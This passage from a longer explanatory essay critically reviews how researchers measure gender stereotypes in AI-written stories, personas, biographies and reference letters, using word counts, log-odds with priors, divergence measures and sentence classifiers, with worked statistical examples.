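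The percentages in the table come from a slightly more careful calculation. Models differ enormously in how often they use these words at all. Gemma 3 12B used 45.55 agency words per 1,000 tokens in its stories for daughters, and GPT-OSS 20B only 16.88. If the filter had happened to remove more of Gemma's daughter stories than its son stories, sons would have seemed to get more agency even if every model treated both children alike. The researchers guard against this with a Poisson model, a standard statistical model for counts:

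ln(expected matches) = ln(tokens) + *α* + *θx*.

Here *x* is −1 for daughters and +1 for sons. Each combination of model, country and narrator has its own *α*, which accounts for how common agency words are in its stories overall, so *θ* reflects only differences between daughters and sons within the same combination. The adjusted log-rate ratio is 2*θ*, the change in the logarithm when *x* goes from −1 to +1. It is 0.082 for agency and −0.069 for communion, almost the same as the raw figures, so missing stories did not distort the result much.

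Chance does not plausibly explain the gaps either. The 95% confidence interval is 0.075 to 0.089 for the agency gap and −0.076 to −0.063 for the communion gap. The researchers also shuffled the labels "daughter" and "son" within each combination 2,000 times, and the real gaps were clearly larger than those produced by shuffling. These checks treat the 16 models as given, so they don't establish that the gaps would appear in other models.

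The difference is certain but small. The published totals give an average story length of about 186 tokens, so a daughter's story contains around 6.0 agency words and 9.2 communion words, and a son's story around 6.5 and 8.6. A parent who read one story of each kind would not notice a difference of about half a word in each category. A word count can't show whether a child would absorb the difference over hundreds of such stories.

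### Warmth does not move as one thing

The overall communion figure hides a difference between the two parts of warmth. Sociability words, which concern friendliness, are 14.4% rarer in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, while morality words, which concern honesty and fairness, are 1.7% more common. Adding the two rates together would also hide this difference. The total would be 68.44 for daughters and 63.51 for sons, a 7% drop that could be misread as slightly less warmth of both kinds. The study's design may partly explain why the morality rates are so similar, because every request called for a clear moral lesson.

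Words for morality are slightly more common in stories for sons, and words for immorality are 19.0% more common, perhaps because these stories have more villains. Stories for sons also have less to do with getting along, well or badly, since both sociable and unsociable words are rarer in them. The researchers' balance score for high against low sociability is 0.031, slightly in the sons' favour, which implies that unsociable words fell by about 17%, more than sociable ones did. Taken alone, that score would make stories for sons seem more sociable.

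The results for agency are more consistent, since ability and assertiveness both rise. Assertiveness rises more, which fits the stereotype. The 13% rise in ability is more surprising, since it matches the 1946 polls more closely than the 2018 polls.

The size of the agency gap also depends on the word list. In the same stories, the rate of agency words is 8.5% higher for sons than for daughters on the list of Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues. Adding the ability and assertiveness rates from the lists of Nicolas and Bai gives 37.53 for daughters and 43.38 for sons, which is 16% higher. Words on both facet lists count twice in this sum, as they do in the warmth total above. Percentages from studies with different dictionaries are therefore not comparable, even when both studies call the category "agency".

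Career words are 112% more common for sons, the largest gap in the table but also the least reliable. The list has only eight career words, which appear 320 times in the whole collection. At most about one story in 200 contains any, and three of the models never used them. The confidence interval runs from 65% to 174%. The gap is probably real for these requests, but a list of office words is a poor tool for studying stories told to small children.

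### Models, narrators and countries

All 15 models with enough stories had a positive balance score, and 14 of the scores were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose score of 0.025 was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 0.402, which means its ratio of agency to communion words was about 49% higher for sons. It was also among the newest models in the study, which suggests that the gap has not simply faded as models improved, although one model is weak evidence of a trend.

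Similar scores can conceal quite different behaviour.

| Model | Change in agency (*G*) | Change in communion (*G*) | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.009 | −0.066 | 0.075 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.096 | 0.002 | 0.094 |

GPT-4.1 uses agency words at the same rate for sons and daughters but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma uses communion words at the same rate for both but more agency words for sons. Fixing the two models would require different changes, which the balance scores alone don't show. The score can also miss a difference altogether. If a model used 10% more agency words and 10% more communion words for sons, its balance score would be zero, although daughters would get blander stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues advise reading the score together with the rates behind it.

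GPT-4.1's results also show why such a small effect has to be measured repeatedly. Each of the five rounds of requests covered 840 combinations of country, narrator and child for every model. GPT-4.1's balance scores were roughly 0.11, 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10. All five were positive, as they were for each of the other 14 models. But a researcher with only one round might have thought GPT-4.1's bias fairly strong if it was the first, or negligible if it was the second.

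The narrator mattered less than one might expect. Agency was higher and communion lower for sons under all 12 narrators, even the family doctor. To test whether the narrator's gender changes the gap, the researchers compared four pairs, such as mother with father and aunt with uncle. They calculated

*I* = *G* with a male narrator − *G* with a female narrator.

Stories for sons used agency words at 1.096 times the rate of stories for daughters when the narrator was male, and at 1.075 times the rate when the narrator was female. That makes *I* about 0.019, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The result for communion was similarly weak.

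Sociability was the clearest exception. Stories for sons had 11% fewer sociability words than stories for daughters when the narrator was female, and 18% fewer when the narrator was male. The gap was 22% for fathers and 9% for grandmothers. The models appear to associate men talking to boys with topics other than friendship. The overall communion score would not show this difference, which is one more reason to report the facets separately.

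The pooled stories for sons also had more agency words and fewer communion words for all 35 countries. The agency gap ranged from 0.4% for the Philippines to 16% for Iran, and the communion gap from 1.6% for India to 13% for Japan. Some of that spread must be chance, since each country has only about 1,800 stories. If those stories vary as much as the rest, the margin of error for one country is around four percentage points either way, so the agency gap is distinguishable from zero for Iran but not for the Philippines.

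These figures show what the models associate with a country's name, not how Iranian or Filipino parents talk to their children. Every story was in English, and the country was only a word in the request. In individual models, some countries also show the reverse of the usual pattern, which can't be seen in the pooled figures because they average across models.

### What a word count cannot attribute

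A dictionary count ignores context, and some of the resulting errors raise one group's score more than the other's. Mohammad argues that words with several meanings do little damage when researchers compare large amounts of text, because the wrong meanings appear on both sides. This holds as long as both sides use the word in the same mix of meanings. For example, "warm" counts as a sociability word. If stories for daughters are set by the fireside more often, mentions of warm soup and warm blankets will raise their sociability rate even if the characters are no friendlier.

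Plot may also affect agency scores. Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz (2023), in *Verbs are associated with agency*, found that people rate verbs as more agentic than nouns, and that texts with more verbs also contain more agentic words, though not more communal ones. A fast-moving adventure may therefore score high on agency whoever the main character is. If models give sons more adventures, the count will correctly show a difference between the stories, but calling it "agency" may wrongly imply that the characters differ too.

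The most serious limitation of *Once Upon a Bias* for studying how models describe women and men is that its counts cover every character in a story. The child the story is for may not be the hero, and the study did not record the hero's gender. Its results are good evidence that models use slightly different vocabulary in stories for daughters and sons, but weak evidence that they write warmer heroines than heroes.

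Muthukumarana and colleagues make much the same distinction. They describe their results as differences in language use, partly because human readers' ratings matched the communion counts far better than the agency counts. Mohammad similarly recommends writing that the use of warmth words rose by some percentage, not that warmth itself rose, and never judging a single sentence by its words' scores.

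The study also includes no stories by human parents, so it can't show whether the models exaggerate the difference or merely reproduce it. Other human writing shows a similar difference. When Mohammad scored posts on X from the United States and Canada, posts with male terms, including those for relatives, generally scored higher on competence, while posts with female terms scored higher on warmth. The exception was posts mentioning grandfathers, which scored higher on warmth than those mentioning daughters or grandmothers.

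## Finding the words that separate male and female characters

A dictionary count includes only words chosen in advance. If a model gave its heroines graceful figures and its heroes square jaws, counts from the agency and communion lists would not show this difference. Researchers can instead compare how often every word appears in texts about women and texts about men, then look for what the words whose frequencies differ most have in common.

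*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) shows how a fixed word list can mislead. The study examined personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, and counted the words that appeared on a published list of stereotypes about Black Americans. GPT-3.5's descriptions of White people contained more of these words than its descriptions of Black people, because the list included "tall" and "athletic", which the model used for both groups. The count also missed recurring themes such as resilience, which appeared mostly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour.

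### Odds ratios and rare words

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 words of stories about men and 10,000 words of stories about women. "Confident" appears 60 times in the men's stories and 30 times in the women's. The odds of a word are its number of occurrences divided by the number of all other words, and the odds ratio divides the men's odds by the women's:

odds ratio = (60 / 9,940) / (30 / 9,970) = 2.01.

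A value above 1 means the word is more common in descriptions of male characters than of female characters, and a value below 1 means the reverse. Since each word makes up a tiny part of a text, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the two rates.

Suppose "intrepid" appears three times in the men's stories and never in the women's. The women's odds are zero, so the odds ratio is infinite and "intrepid" goes to the top of the list, although all three occurrences could have come from a single story. If the word also appeared once in the women's stories, its ratio would be 3, still above "confident". A list ranked by odds ratio therefore tends to fill up with rare words.

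The political scientists Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn described a remedy in *Fightin' Words* (2008), which compared the vocabulary of political opponents. It adds the counts from a background text, called the prior, to both groups. If a word appears *y* times among a group's *n* words, and *α* times among the *α*₀ words of the background, the group's adjusted log-odds are

*L* = ln[(*y* + *α*) / (*n* + *α*₀ − *y* − *α*)].

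The researcher calculates *L* for men and for women and takes the difference, *δ* = *L*(men) − *L*(women). The next step is to estimate how much *δ* would vary by chance:

*σ*² ≈ 1 / (*y*(men) + *α*) + 1 / (*y*(women) + *α*).

Dividing *δ* by *σ* gives a z-score. By convention, a word counts as distinctive if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time if the groups did not differ. The results below use a background of 10,000 words, in which "confident" appears 40 times and "intrepid" once.

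| Word | Men | Women | Odds ratio | *δ* | *σ* | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| confident | 60 | 30 | 2.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.30 |
| intrepid | 3 | 0 | infinite | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.24 |

"Confident" makes the list and "intrepid" does not, but this result depends on the size of the background, which the researcher chooses. With a background ten times as large and the same mix of words, the z-score for "confident" falls to 1.01 and the word drops off the list. The formula also treats every occurrence as separate evidence, so if one long story mentions a dragon twenty times, "dragon" will look like a much more reliable difference between the genders than it is.

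### How far apart two vocabularies are

Sometimes a researcher wants one number for the whole difference between two vocabularies. The usual choice is Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *P* be each word's share of the men's texts, *Q* its share of the women's texts and *M* the average of the two shares. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*),

where each sum runs over all the words. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two groups have no words in common. Here is an example in which the stories contain only three adjectives.

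| Word | *P* (men) | *Q* (women) | *M* | *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) | *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brave | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.257 | −0.161 |
| clever | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| kind | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.161 | 0.257 |

Both columns add up to 0.096, so the divergence is 0.096. It would still be 0.096 if the men were kind and the women brave, or if the words were "tall", "thin" and "blonde". The number measures how much the descriptions differ, so someone has to go back to the words to find out which ones go with which gender.

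Divergence also arises by chance. If a researcher drew ten adjectives for each gender from the same mix of the three words, the two samples would have an average divergence of about 0.07, not far below the example's. With 1,000 adjectives for each gender, the average would be about 0.0007. A larger vocabulary raises the average, because more words can differ in count by chance.

A raw divergence is hard to interpret without a baseline. Researchers can get one by shuffling the gender labels among the stories, as Muthukumarana and colleagues did for their word counts. Shuffling whole stories rather than single words also guards against mistaking a word repeated within one story, such as "dragon", for a gender difference.

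### Flattering words as stereotypes

Cheng and colleagues applied log-odds with a prior to AI-written personas. They borrowed the idea of markedness from linguistics, where it means that people mention some categories explicitly, as in "male nurse", and treat others as the default. They took White people and men as the defaults. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 90 descriptions for every combination of five ethnic groups and three genders, or 2,700 in total. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women, for example, only if it passed the threshold against both the White personas and the male ones.

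The distinctive words for women included "delicate", "petite", "beautiful", "grace" and "jewelry". Those for men included "beard", "jawline", "muscular", "sports" and "jeans". Nearly all of these concern appearance rather than communion or agency. This may be partly because the models were asked to describe a person, often in the first person, and some replies begin in front of a mirror. Still, counting only warmth and competence words would have missed the main difference between these texts.

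The few words that bear on warmth and agency don't fit the usual stereotype. "Friendly" was among the top words for men. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was distinctive only of women, and most of all of Middle Eastern women. The researchers also asked for 30 stories for each of the 15 groups, and the words that distinguished those about women of colour in particular included "determined" and "dreams".

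The personas were also very positive. GPT-4's averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93 on a standard sentiment program's scale from −1 to 1, and none of the top words was negative. Cheng and colleagues argue that such words can still stereotype people. Their main example is resilience, since constantly praising Black women for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal. They cite research that links the ideal of the "strong Black woman" to psychological distress and poor health. They also object that White personas get everyday descriptions, while descriptions of other groups focus on heritage and culture, as if ethnicity were the most important fact about a person.

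They extend the argument to words that contradict a stereotype. People normally mention what is relevant, so calling only women "independent" implies that independence is remarkable in a woman. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because "delicate" counts as a stereotype of women and "independent" counts as reinforcing one. The results would clearly count against the theory only if men and women got both words equally often. In effect, the method tests for any difference, and calling that difference a stereotype depends on the researchers' interpretation. The health research does support their worry about resilience, though it concerns women who live with that ideal, not people who read AI-written personas.

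### When the model chooses the gender

Cheng and colleagues stated the gender of every persona. Mickel and colleagues asked whether the differences persist when the user doesn't specify gender. Their method, GAS(P), has four steps: generate, associate, statistically test and probe.

The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to generate personas and biographies for 63 occupations. In one set of prompts, they specified that the person was a woman, a man or non-binary, and generated 100 texts for each combination of occupation, gender and wording. In the other set, they left gender out and kept sampling until they had at least 100 texts about women and 100 about men for each occupation and wording, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They skipped occupations in which women or men made up less than 10% of the texts, so the results exclude jobs that a model assigned almost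 entirely to one gender.

A program assigned each text a gender by counting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". It was right for more than 99.6% of the texts whose gender the researchers knew. It could not classify about 20% of GPT-3.5's texts from the open requests, compared with 6% for GPT-4o-mini and 2% for Llama.

The statistical test used log-odds with a prior, calculated separately for each occupation so that the mix of jobs could not affect the lists. The prior was based on a mixture of ordinary English and the generated texts, and the researchers adjusted its weight until common words such as "the" no longer appeared on the lists. This made the lists easier to read, but the weight also affected which informative words stayed on them, as it did for "confident".

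This step produced four lists for each occupation and model: words distinctive of women and of men when the model chose the gender, and the same when the request stated it. To compare the lists, the researchers represented each word as a word vector, a list of numbers that lies close to those of words with similar meanings. For each word on list *A*, they found the nearest word on list *B*, and then averaged these distances to get *D*(*A*, *B*). Their bias score for a list *S* is

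score = *D*(*S*, stated women) − *D*(*S*, stated men).

Suppose *S* consists of "compassion" and "inspire". If their nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 on the stated women's list, and 0.5 and 0.4 on the stated men's list, the score is the difference between the mean distances, 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25. A negative score means the words in *S* are closer to those the model uses when asked for a woman.

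When the models chose a character's gender themselves, women tended to have negative scores and men positive ones in all three models, and the gap was far too large to be chance. So the differences don't arise only because a prompt draws attention to gender, which was a serious doubt about studies whose prompts state it. On average, the association between gender and score was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

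The score does not show that the differences are stereotypes. Mickel and colleagues point out that "wife" and "husband" alone could separate the lists. They removed pronouns before comparing the lists, but one published set of words for software engineers still includes names such as "Priya", "Aisha", "Jason" and "Jim". Any names left in would have pushed the scores apart even if the model described male and female characters the same way.

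The argument therefore depends heavily on the final step, probing. In an early version of the study, the researchers read the distinctive words, checked how the texts used them and sorted many of them into 15 categories drawn from social science. They then counted the occupations in which each category had at least one distinctive word. Words for empathy, care, mental health, the environment and appearance were mostly distinctive of women. So were words for excellence, university, resilience, inspiration, advocacy and diversity. Soccer, basketball and golf were distinctive of men, and yoga was distinctive of women. Family words were more often distinctive of men. Mickel and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the stereotype and suspect that developers deliberately corrected for it.

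The empathy words fit the stereotype that women are communal. The excellence words, which include "accomplished", "awards" and "prestigious", are harder to interpret. A separate category covers "PhD" and "doctorate". Most readers would take the words in both categories as signs of ability, and the models used them mainly to describe women. Mickel and colleagues consider them harmful because stories of individual excellence suggest that anyone can overcome discrimination by working hard. Readers may draw that lesson, but the study does not test this. If the models had given the doctorates to men, critics could have called that a stereotype too, with better support from the psychological literature.

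Mickel and colleagues conclude more broadly that adding women does not by itself change how a model portrays them, and may make those portrayals more numerous. Suppose a model mentions empathy in 30% of its biographies of female engineers and 10% of those of male engineers. If 100 of 1,000 biographies are of women, 30 of those 100 mention empathy. If a developer raises the number of women to 600 and changes nothing else, 180 do. The number of women's biographies that don't mention empathy also rises, from 70 to 420, so whether the change is worse overall depends on how objectionable one finds the mentions of empathy.

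### Beyond women and men

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) studied nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people as well as women and men. They first surveyed 97 people about how society views each group. Respondents placed women highest on warmth and men highest on competence. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did the same when asked similar questions, while Gemini 1.5 diverged more.

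The researchers then asked the three models for descriptions and stories, and extracted the nouns, adjectives and verbs. They used the dictionaries of Nicolas and Bai to classify the words as warmth or competence. If a word wasn't listed, they compared its word vector with the average vector of their own warmth or competence terms. This covers far more vocabulary than a dictionary alone, but their competence terms include both "intelligent" and "assertive", so the method puts ability and assertiveness in one category.

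Most groups received more warmth words than competence words. The groups' competence ranking roughly matched the survey's, though Ostrow and Lopez describe the numerical results as less consistent than those from the questionnaires. To find each group's typical words, they adapted the odds ratio from research on reference letters. Their version divides a word's probability in texts about one group by its probability in all the texts, with no prior. They report 50 texts per group, although five prompts run five times would give 25 per model, and either number is small for identifying typical words.

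GPT-3.5's top five words for women were "presence", "power", "kindness", "mountains" and "compassion". For men they were "dragon", "demeanor", "appearance", "courage" and "shoulders". "Kindness" and "compassion" fit the claim that women's stories centre on warmth, but "power" counts against it. "Dragon" and "mountains" probably come from a handful of stories. The evidence that men's stories centre on competence is weaker and rests partly on quoted passages, such as one about a man who gains strength and confidence by learning to climb.

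The texts about minorities are more striking, because the models often wrote about struggle when the character was nonbinary, bisexual or lesbian. In one story, villagers condemn a bisexual character as a threat to their morals. Ostrow and Lopez object that such stories present suffering as the most typical part of these people's lives. That objection is sound if nearly every story takes this form. But the condemnation in this story comes from the villagers, and the story may well be sympathetic to the character. A reader can't tell from a list of words whether a model portrayed a character as immoral or wrote about prejudice.

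### Extracting the protagonist's traits

Restricting word comparisons to words that describe the main character can make them more relevant. For *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) collected 5,531 bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. The requests came from a mother, father or parent and were for a daughter, son or child. Many also gave a nationality, religion or ethnicity. Two people listed the protagonist's attributes in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o listed them in the rest.

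The attributes most strongly associated with daughters were "hair", "gentle", "imaginative" and "loving", while those for sons were "young", "adventurous", "hero", "eager" and "brave". Stories for daughters had 55% more attributes related to appearance than stories for sons. Physical traits made up only about 13% of all attributes, so this could mean a rise from, for example, 10% to 15.5%. Associations with words in the full text of the stories were weak. The strongest for daughters was "flower", with a correlation of 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

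Rooein and colleagues also trained a program to guess from a story whether the request had mentioned a daughter, a son or a child. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common answer. This is a useful alternative to Jensen–Shannon divergence because the program's accuracy can be compared with chance and is measured on stories it has not seen. The researchers say they removed "girl", "boy" and "child" from the text first. If pronouns and names remained, the program may have relied on those rather than on story content such as flowers and dragons.

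The study's abstract describes the appearance result as a comparison of girl and boy protagonists, but the requests specified only the child who would hear the story, as in *Once Upon a Bias*. In the study's opening example, GPT-4o's story for a son is called "The Brave Little Sparrow".

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in eight languages, with 349,920 stories from three small open models. Another model, Qwen 3 14B, extracted the adjectives describing each protagonist. The two larger story-writing models, each with eight billion parameters, used more communal adjectives in stories for girls in every language. Llama 3.1 8B used more agency words in stories for boys, especially in Japanese and Spanish, while Qwen 3 8B favoured boys mainly with words for intellect, such as "wise" and "clever". Mickel and colleagues found the opposite in biographies of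 professionals, where signs of ability were more common for women, so the stereotype of competence evidently differs between those biographies and stories for six-year-olds.

Two people checked the attributes extracted from 800 stories and found about 86% at least partly supported by the text. This shows that the extractor seldom invents traits, but it doesn't show whether the extractor describes boys and girls the same way. A child who climbs a cliff to rescue a lamb is both brave and caring, and either word would pass the check. If the extractor tends to label such a child "brave" when it's a boy and "caring" when it's a girl, it adds a gender difference that isn't in the stories. Researchers could test for this by swapping the names and pronouns in a story and running the extractor again.

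Ouyang and colleagues also report Jensen–Shannon divergence, but without a shuffled-label baseline. The smallest model they tested, Llama 3.2 1B, had directional scores close to zero, meaning it favoured neither gender in any category, yet its divergence was relatively high in Swahili and Russian. Random variation would produce this pattern, so a baseline is needed. The Swahili result is especially doubtful because only 59% of the model's Swahili stories passed the language check. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 31% of Swahili stories passed, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the larger models maintained high quality in all the languages.

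Grammatical gender can also inflate divergence. Llama 3.1 8B had higher divergence in Spanish, Russian and Arabic than in languages without it. In Spanish, a curious boy is "curioso" and a curious girl is "curiosa". Unless the analysis treats these as the same word, it will count a difference even though the model gave both children the same trait.

### From a list of words to a stereotype

Comparing all words requires many tests. If a researcher tests 4,000 words and male and female characters are described no differently, about 200 words will still pass a 5% threshold by chance. The prior reduces that number, but even a list of 50 such words will contain several that seem to fit a stereotype, and a reader who sees only those can't tell how many others did not.

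When words are sorted into categories, larger categories are more likely to show a difference by chance. Mickel and colleagues' excellence category contains 29 words, while their caring category contains only three ("nurturing", "warm" and "care"). If each word had an independent 2.5% chance of wrongly appearing as distinctive of women, the excellence category would register by chance in about 52% of occupations and the caring category in 7%. Chance would favour men just as often, so women and men can still be compared fairly within a category, but the excellence results can't be compared fairly with the caring results. Some words also belong to more than one category. "Compassionate" and "empathetic" count as both empathy and advocacy, so one difference can appear as two findings.

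The researchers also chose the categories after seeing the words. Mickel and colleagues' conference poster describes a less subjective approach. Software sorted the words into 1,500 clusters by similarity, and the researchers looked at those at least 50% more common for one gender. People still decided which of those clusters matched a stereotype, and the poster reports only that some did.

Such decisions would be more convincing if raters labeled the words as communal, agentic or neither without knowing which gender each came from. "Determined" would then get the same label whether it described a woman or a man. Researchers could also find the distinctive words in half of the texts and test them in the other half, where most words that stood out by chance would not do so again. Publishing the complete lists also helps, because readers can look for words that don't fit, such as "friendly"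 for men in *Marked Personas*.

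## Classifying whole sentences as agentic or communal

A word list can miss kindness that a writer conveys without using a listed word, as Ruth's sketch showed. Some researchers have therefore trained programs called classifiers to label whole sentences. Much of this work is about reference letters, which can affect whether someone gets a job.

### Reference letters from ChatGPT

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, had GPT-3.5 write reference letters from two types of request. The simpler type gave only a name (Kelly for women, Joseph for men), gender, age and occupation. Using five ages and 12 occupations, this produced 120 letters. The researchers counted words from short lists and calculated odds ratios, which are above 1 when words are more common in the men's letters. The ratios were 1.18 for agentic words, 1.08 for ability words and 0.91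 for communal words. All three fit the stereotype, but the differences are modest and come from only 60 letters per name, with no reported margin of error. They could also reflect something about the names Kelly and Joseph other than gender.

The other requests included a biography. Wan and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia pages about actors, comedians, writers and similar people, and made male and female versions by changing names and pronouns. GPT-3.5 wrote 6,028 letters from these biographies, 3,014 for each gender. Changing the gender occasionally made a biography implausible. For example, Alpaca, a second model in the study, recommended a Christoph Walters known for playing Shug, a female character in *The Color Purple*.

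The words most typical of each gender in GPT-3.5's biography-based letters only partly match the contrast in the paper's title. "Warm" and "emotional" were among the top ten adjectives for women, but "kind", which is on the study's own list of communal words, was among the top ten for men, along with "generous" and "humble". The top nouns for women included "trailblazer" and "force", which is on the study's agentic list. The title comes from a pair of letters written from prompts without biographies, in which Kelly is well liked and Joseph is a natural leader. The rankings, which also put "weekly" on the women's list, are weak evidence either way because they use plain odds ratios, which favour rare words.

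The sentence classifier provides the stronger evidence. The researchers trained it on biographies that ChatGPT had rewritten in an agentic style and in a communal one. They then used it to calculate the percentage of agentic sentences in each letter, which was higher on average in letters for men.

### How large the difference was

Wan and colleagues report this difference as a t statistic:

*t* = [mean(men) − mean(women)] / √[*s*²(men) / *n*(men) + *s*²(women) / *n*(women)].

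Here *n* is the number of letters and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the letters for one gender vary. The denominator estimates how much the difference between the two means would vary by chance. GPT-3.5's letters gave *t* = 10.47, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

A large *t* does not imply a large difference, because *t* also grows with the number of letters. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, leaves that number out. It is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. If both groups have *n* letters and the same standard deviation, then *t* = *d* × √(*n* / 2), and so

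*d* = 10.47 × √(2 / 3,014) ≈ 0.27.

The letters about men were therefore about 0.27 standard deviations more agentic. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter about a man would be more agentic than one about a woman 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With only 30 letters for each gender, the same effect would typically give a *t* of about 1, which is not statistically significant. Alpaca had a lower *t* than GPT-3.5, at 8.42, but it produced fewer usable letters (4,228). If half were about each gender, the difference was about 0.26 standard deviations, nearly the same as for GPT-3.5.

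The researchers also argue that the models amplify bias when they invent details. They used another program to check which sentences in a letter the biography supported, and treated the rest as invented. In the women's letters, the invented sentences were significantly less agentic than the letters as a whole. For men, the researchers tested only whether the invented sentences were *more* agentic, and got a p-value of 1.00. In a one-sided test, a value so close to 1 is strong evidence of a difference in the opposite direction. The invented sentences were therefore less agentic for both genders, perhaps because Wikipedia pages rarely mention communal traits, such as being pleasant to work with, so sentences about them were counted as invented. The researchers did not test whether the gap between women and men is wider in invented sentences than in the rest.

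### Building a better classifier

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, introduced a larger test, the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE). They first split Wikipedia biographies into sentences. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased each sentence twice, once to sound achievement-oriented (agentic) and once to sound social or service-oriented (communal). In the paper's example, the agentic version describes someone as "in charge of people and projects", while the communal version describes them as part of a team.

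Two native English speakers then labelled each paraphrase as agentic, communal or neutral. GPT-3.5's intended label counted as a third vote, and the majority label became final. Another person settled the few cases in which all three votes differed. Removing ambiguous sentences left 1,914 agentic and 1,810 communal sentences, 3,724 in total.

They used 80% of these to train BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt for sorting text. BERT converts a sentence into numbers, and a final layer uses them to compute a probability for each label. Training adjusts the model until the right label usually gets the higher probability. The trained classifier picks the more likely label, so a sentence with a 51% probability of being agentic counts the same as one with a 99% probability.

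| Method | Accuracy on 373 test sentences |
|---|---|
| Matching words from agentic and communal lists | 46.65% |
| Labelling by positive or negative tone | 52.28% |
| Classifier from the 2023 letter study | 66.49% |
| New BERT classifier | 91.69% |

The first classifier scored 66.49% here, compared with around 90% on its own test texts, which were rewritten biographies. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on the material. Word matching scored 46.65%, which is exactly the share of communal sentences in the test set (174 of 373). A program that always answered "communal" would get this score, and it would also match the other accuracy measures that Wan and Chang report for word matching. The method evidently gave every sentence the same label, perhaps because of how it handled sentences without any listed words. This is a reason not to judge single sentences by word lists, but it has little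 bearing on comparisons of word rates across thousands of stories.

A classifier that is right 92% of the time can still measure a small gap if its error rate is the same for agentic and communal sentences and for both genders. Such errors multiply the gap by 2 × 0.9169 − 1, or about 0.83, so a true difference of 6 percentage points would appear as 5. Errors can create a gap where none exists only if their rates differ by gender.

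### Results by gender and race

LABE consists of 5,400 bare requests for biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors. Each states a name, a gender and one of four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). Wan and Chang gave the requests to GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each group of people, they computed

agency gap = % agentic sentences − % communal sentences.

In GPT-3.5's reference letters, 57.92% of the sentences about men were agentic and 42.08% communal, a gap of about 15.8 percentage points. The gap for women was 6.5 points, which is 9.3 points smaller. Because each sentence gets one of only two labels, this 9.3-point difference is twice the difference in the share of agentic sentences, which was 4.7 points, or about one sentence in a letter of 20.

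The benchmark's main score is the variance of these gaps across groups. With two groups, the variance is half the square of the difference between their gaps, in this case 9.33² / 2, or about 43.5. Squaring exaggerates the contrast between models. In professor reviews, Llama 3's gender difference was 1.8 times GPT-3.5's, but its variance was 3.1 times as high. The variance also does not show which group the model described as more agentic.

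Wan and Chang call Llama 3 the most biased of the three models because it had the highest average variance. That average depends heavily on the professor reviews, and Llama 3 had the lowest overall variance for biographies.

Texts about men were more agentic than texts about women in all 36 comparisons, which covered three models, three types of text and four racial groups. The difference in agency gap ranged from 2.4, for GPT-3.5's reviews of Black professors, to 22.2, for Llama 3's reviews of Asian professors.

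The results for race were less uniform. Across the nine combinations of model and text type, Black people had the lowest agency gap in seven and Hispanic people in two. White people had the highest in six and Asian people in three, which contradicts the researchers' statement that White people received more agentic text than everyone else in every task. When the researchers grouped people by both race and gender, Black women had the lowest score in five combinations and Hispanic women in the other four.

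### Are the models more biased than people?

Wan and Chang conclude that text from language models tends to have a larger gender difference than human writing. They used the same classifier to compare the models' text with existing collections of text.

| Gender difference in agency gap | Comparison texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.12 | 8.49 | 10.87 | 8.52 |
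| Professor reviews | 1.86 | 6.57 | 8.14 | 11.52 |
| Reference letters | 4.64 | 9.33 | 10.85 | 9.45 |

For biographies, the claim is mostly wrong. The gender difference was larger in the human-written biographies than in those from two of the three models, and Mistral's was only slightly larger than the human one. In the human texts, men's biographies were more agentic than women's in 25 of 28 professions, with painters the clearest exception.

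The professor reviews support the claim, but not very firmly. The human sample contains 2,069 reviews of men but only 447 of women. Results for single departments range from 43.9 towards men in accounting to 20.8 towards women in fine arts. Such variation is expected when some departments have only 10 or 20 reviews of women. The overall figure of 1.86 is more stable, but its margin of error is probably still several points.

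The reference letters in this comparison were all written by language models. Wan and Chang could not find a large public collection of real letters, so they used the biography-based letters from the 2023 study. The comparison suggests that models differentiate less between women and men when a request includes a biography, as one would expect if much of the difference comes from what they have to make up. By the better classifier, 57.5% of the sentences about men in those letters were agentic, compared with 55.2% for women. If a letter has 12 sentences, this is one extra agentic sentence in every three or four letters about men.

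### One label for every sentence

The classifier has no neutral category, although the human labellers did, so it has to label "He lives in Leeds with two cats" as either agentic or communal. It also gives only one label to a sentence that is both, such as "She led the campaign to build a refuge". Because ambiguous sentences were removed, the test set contains few of these hard cases, and accuracy on real text may well be below 92%.

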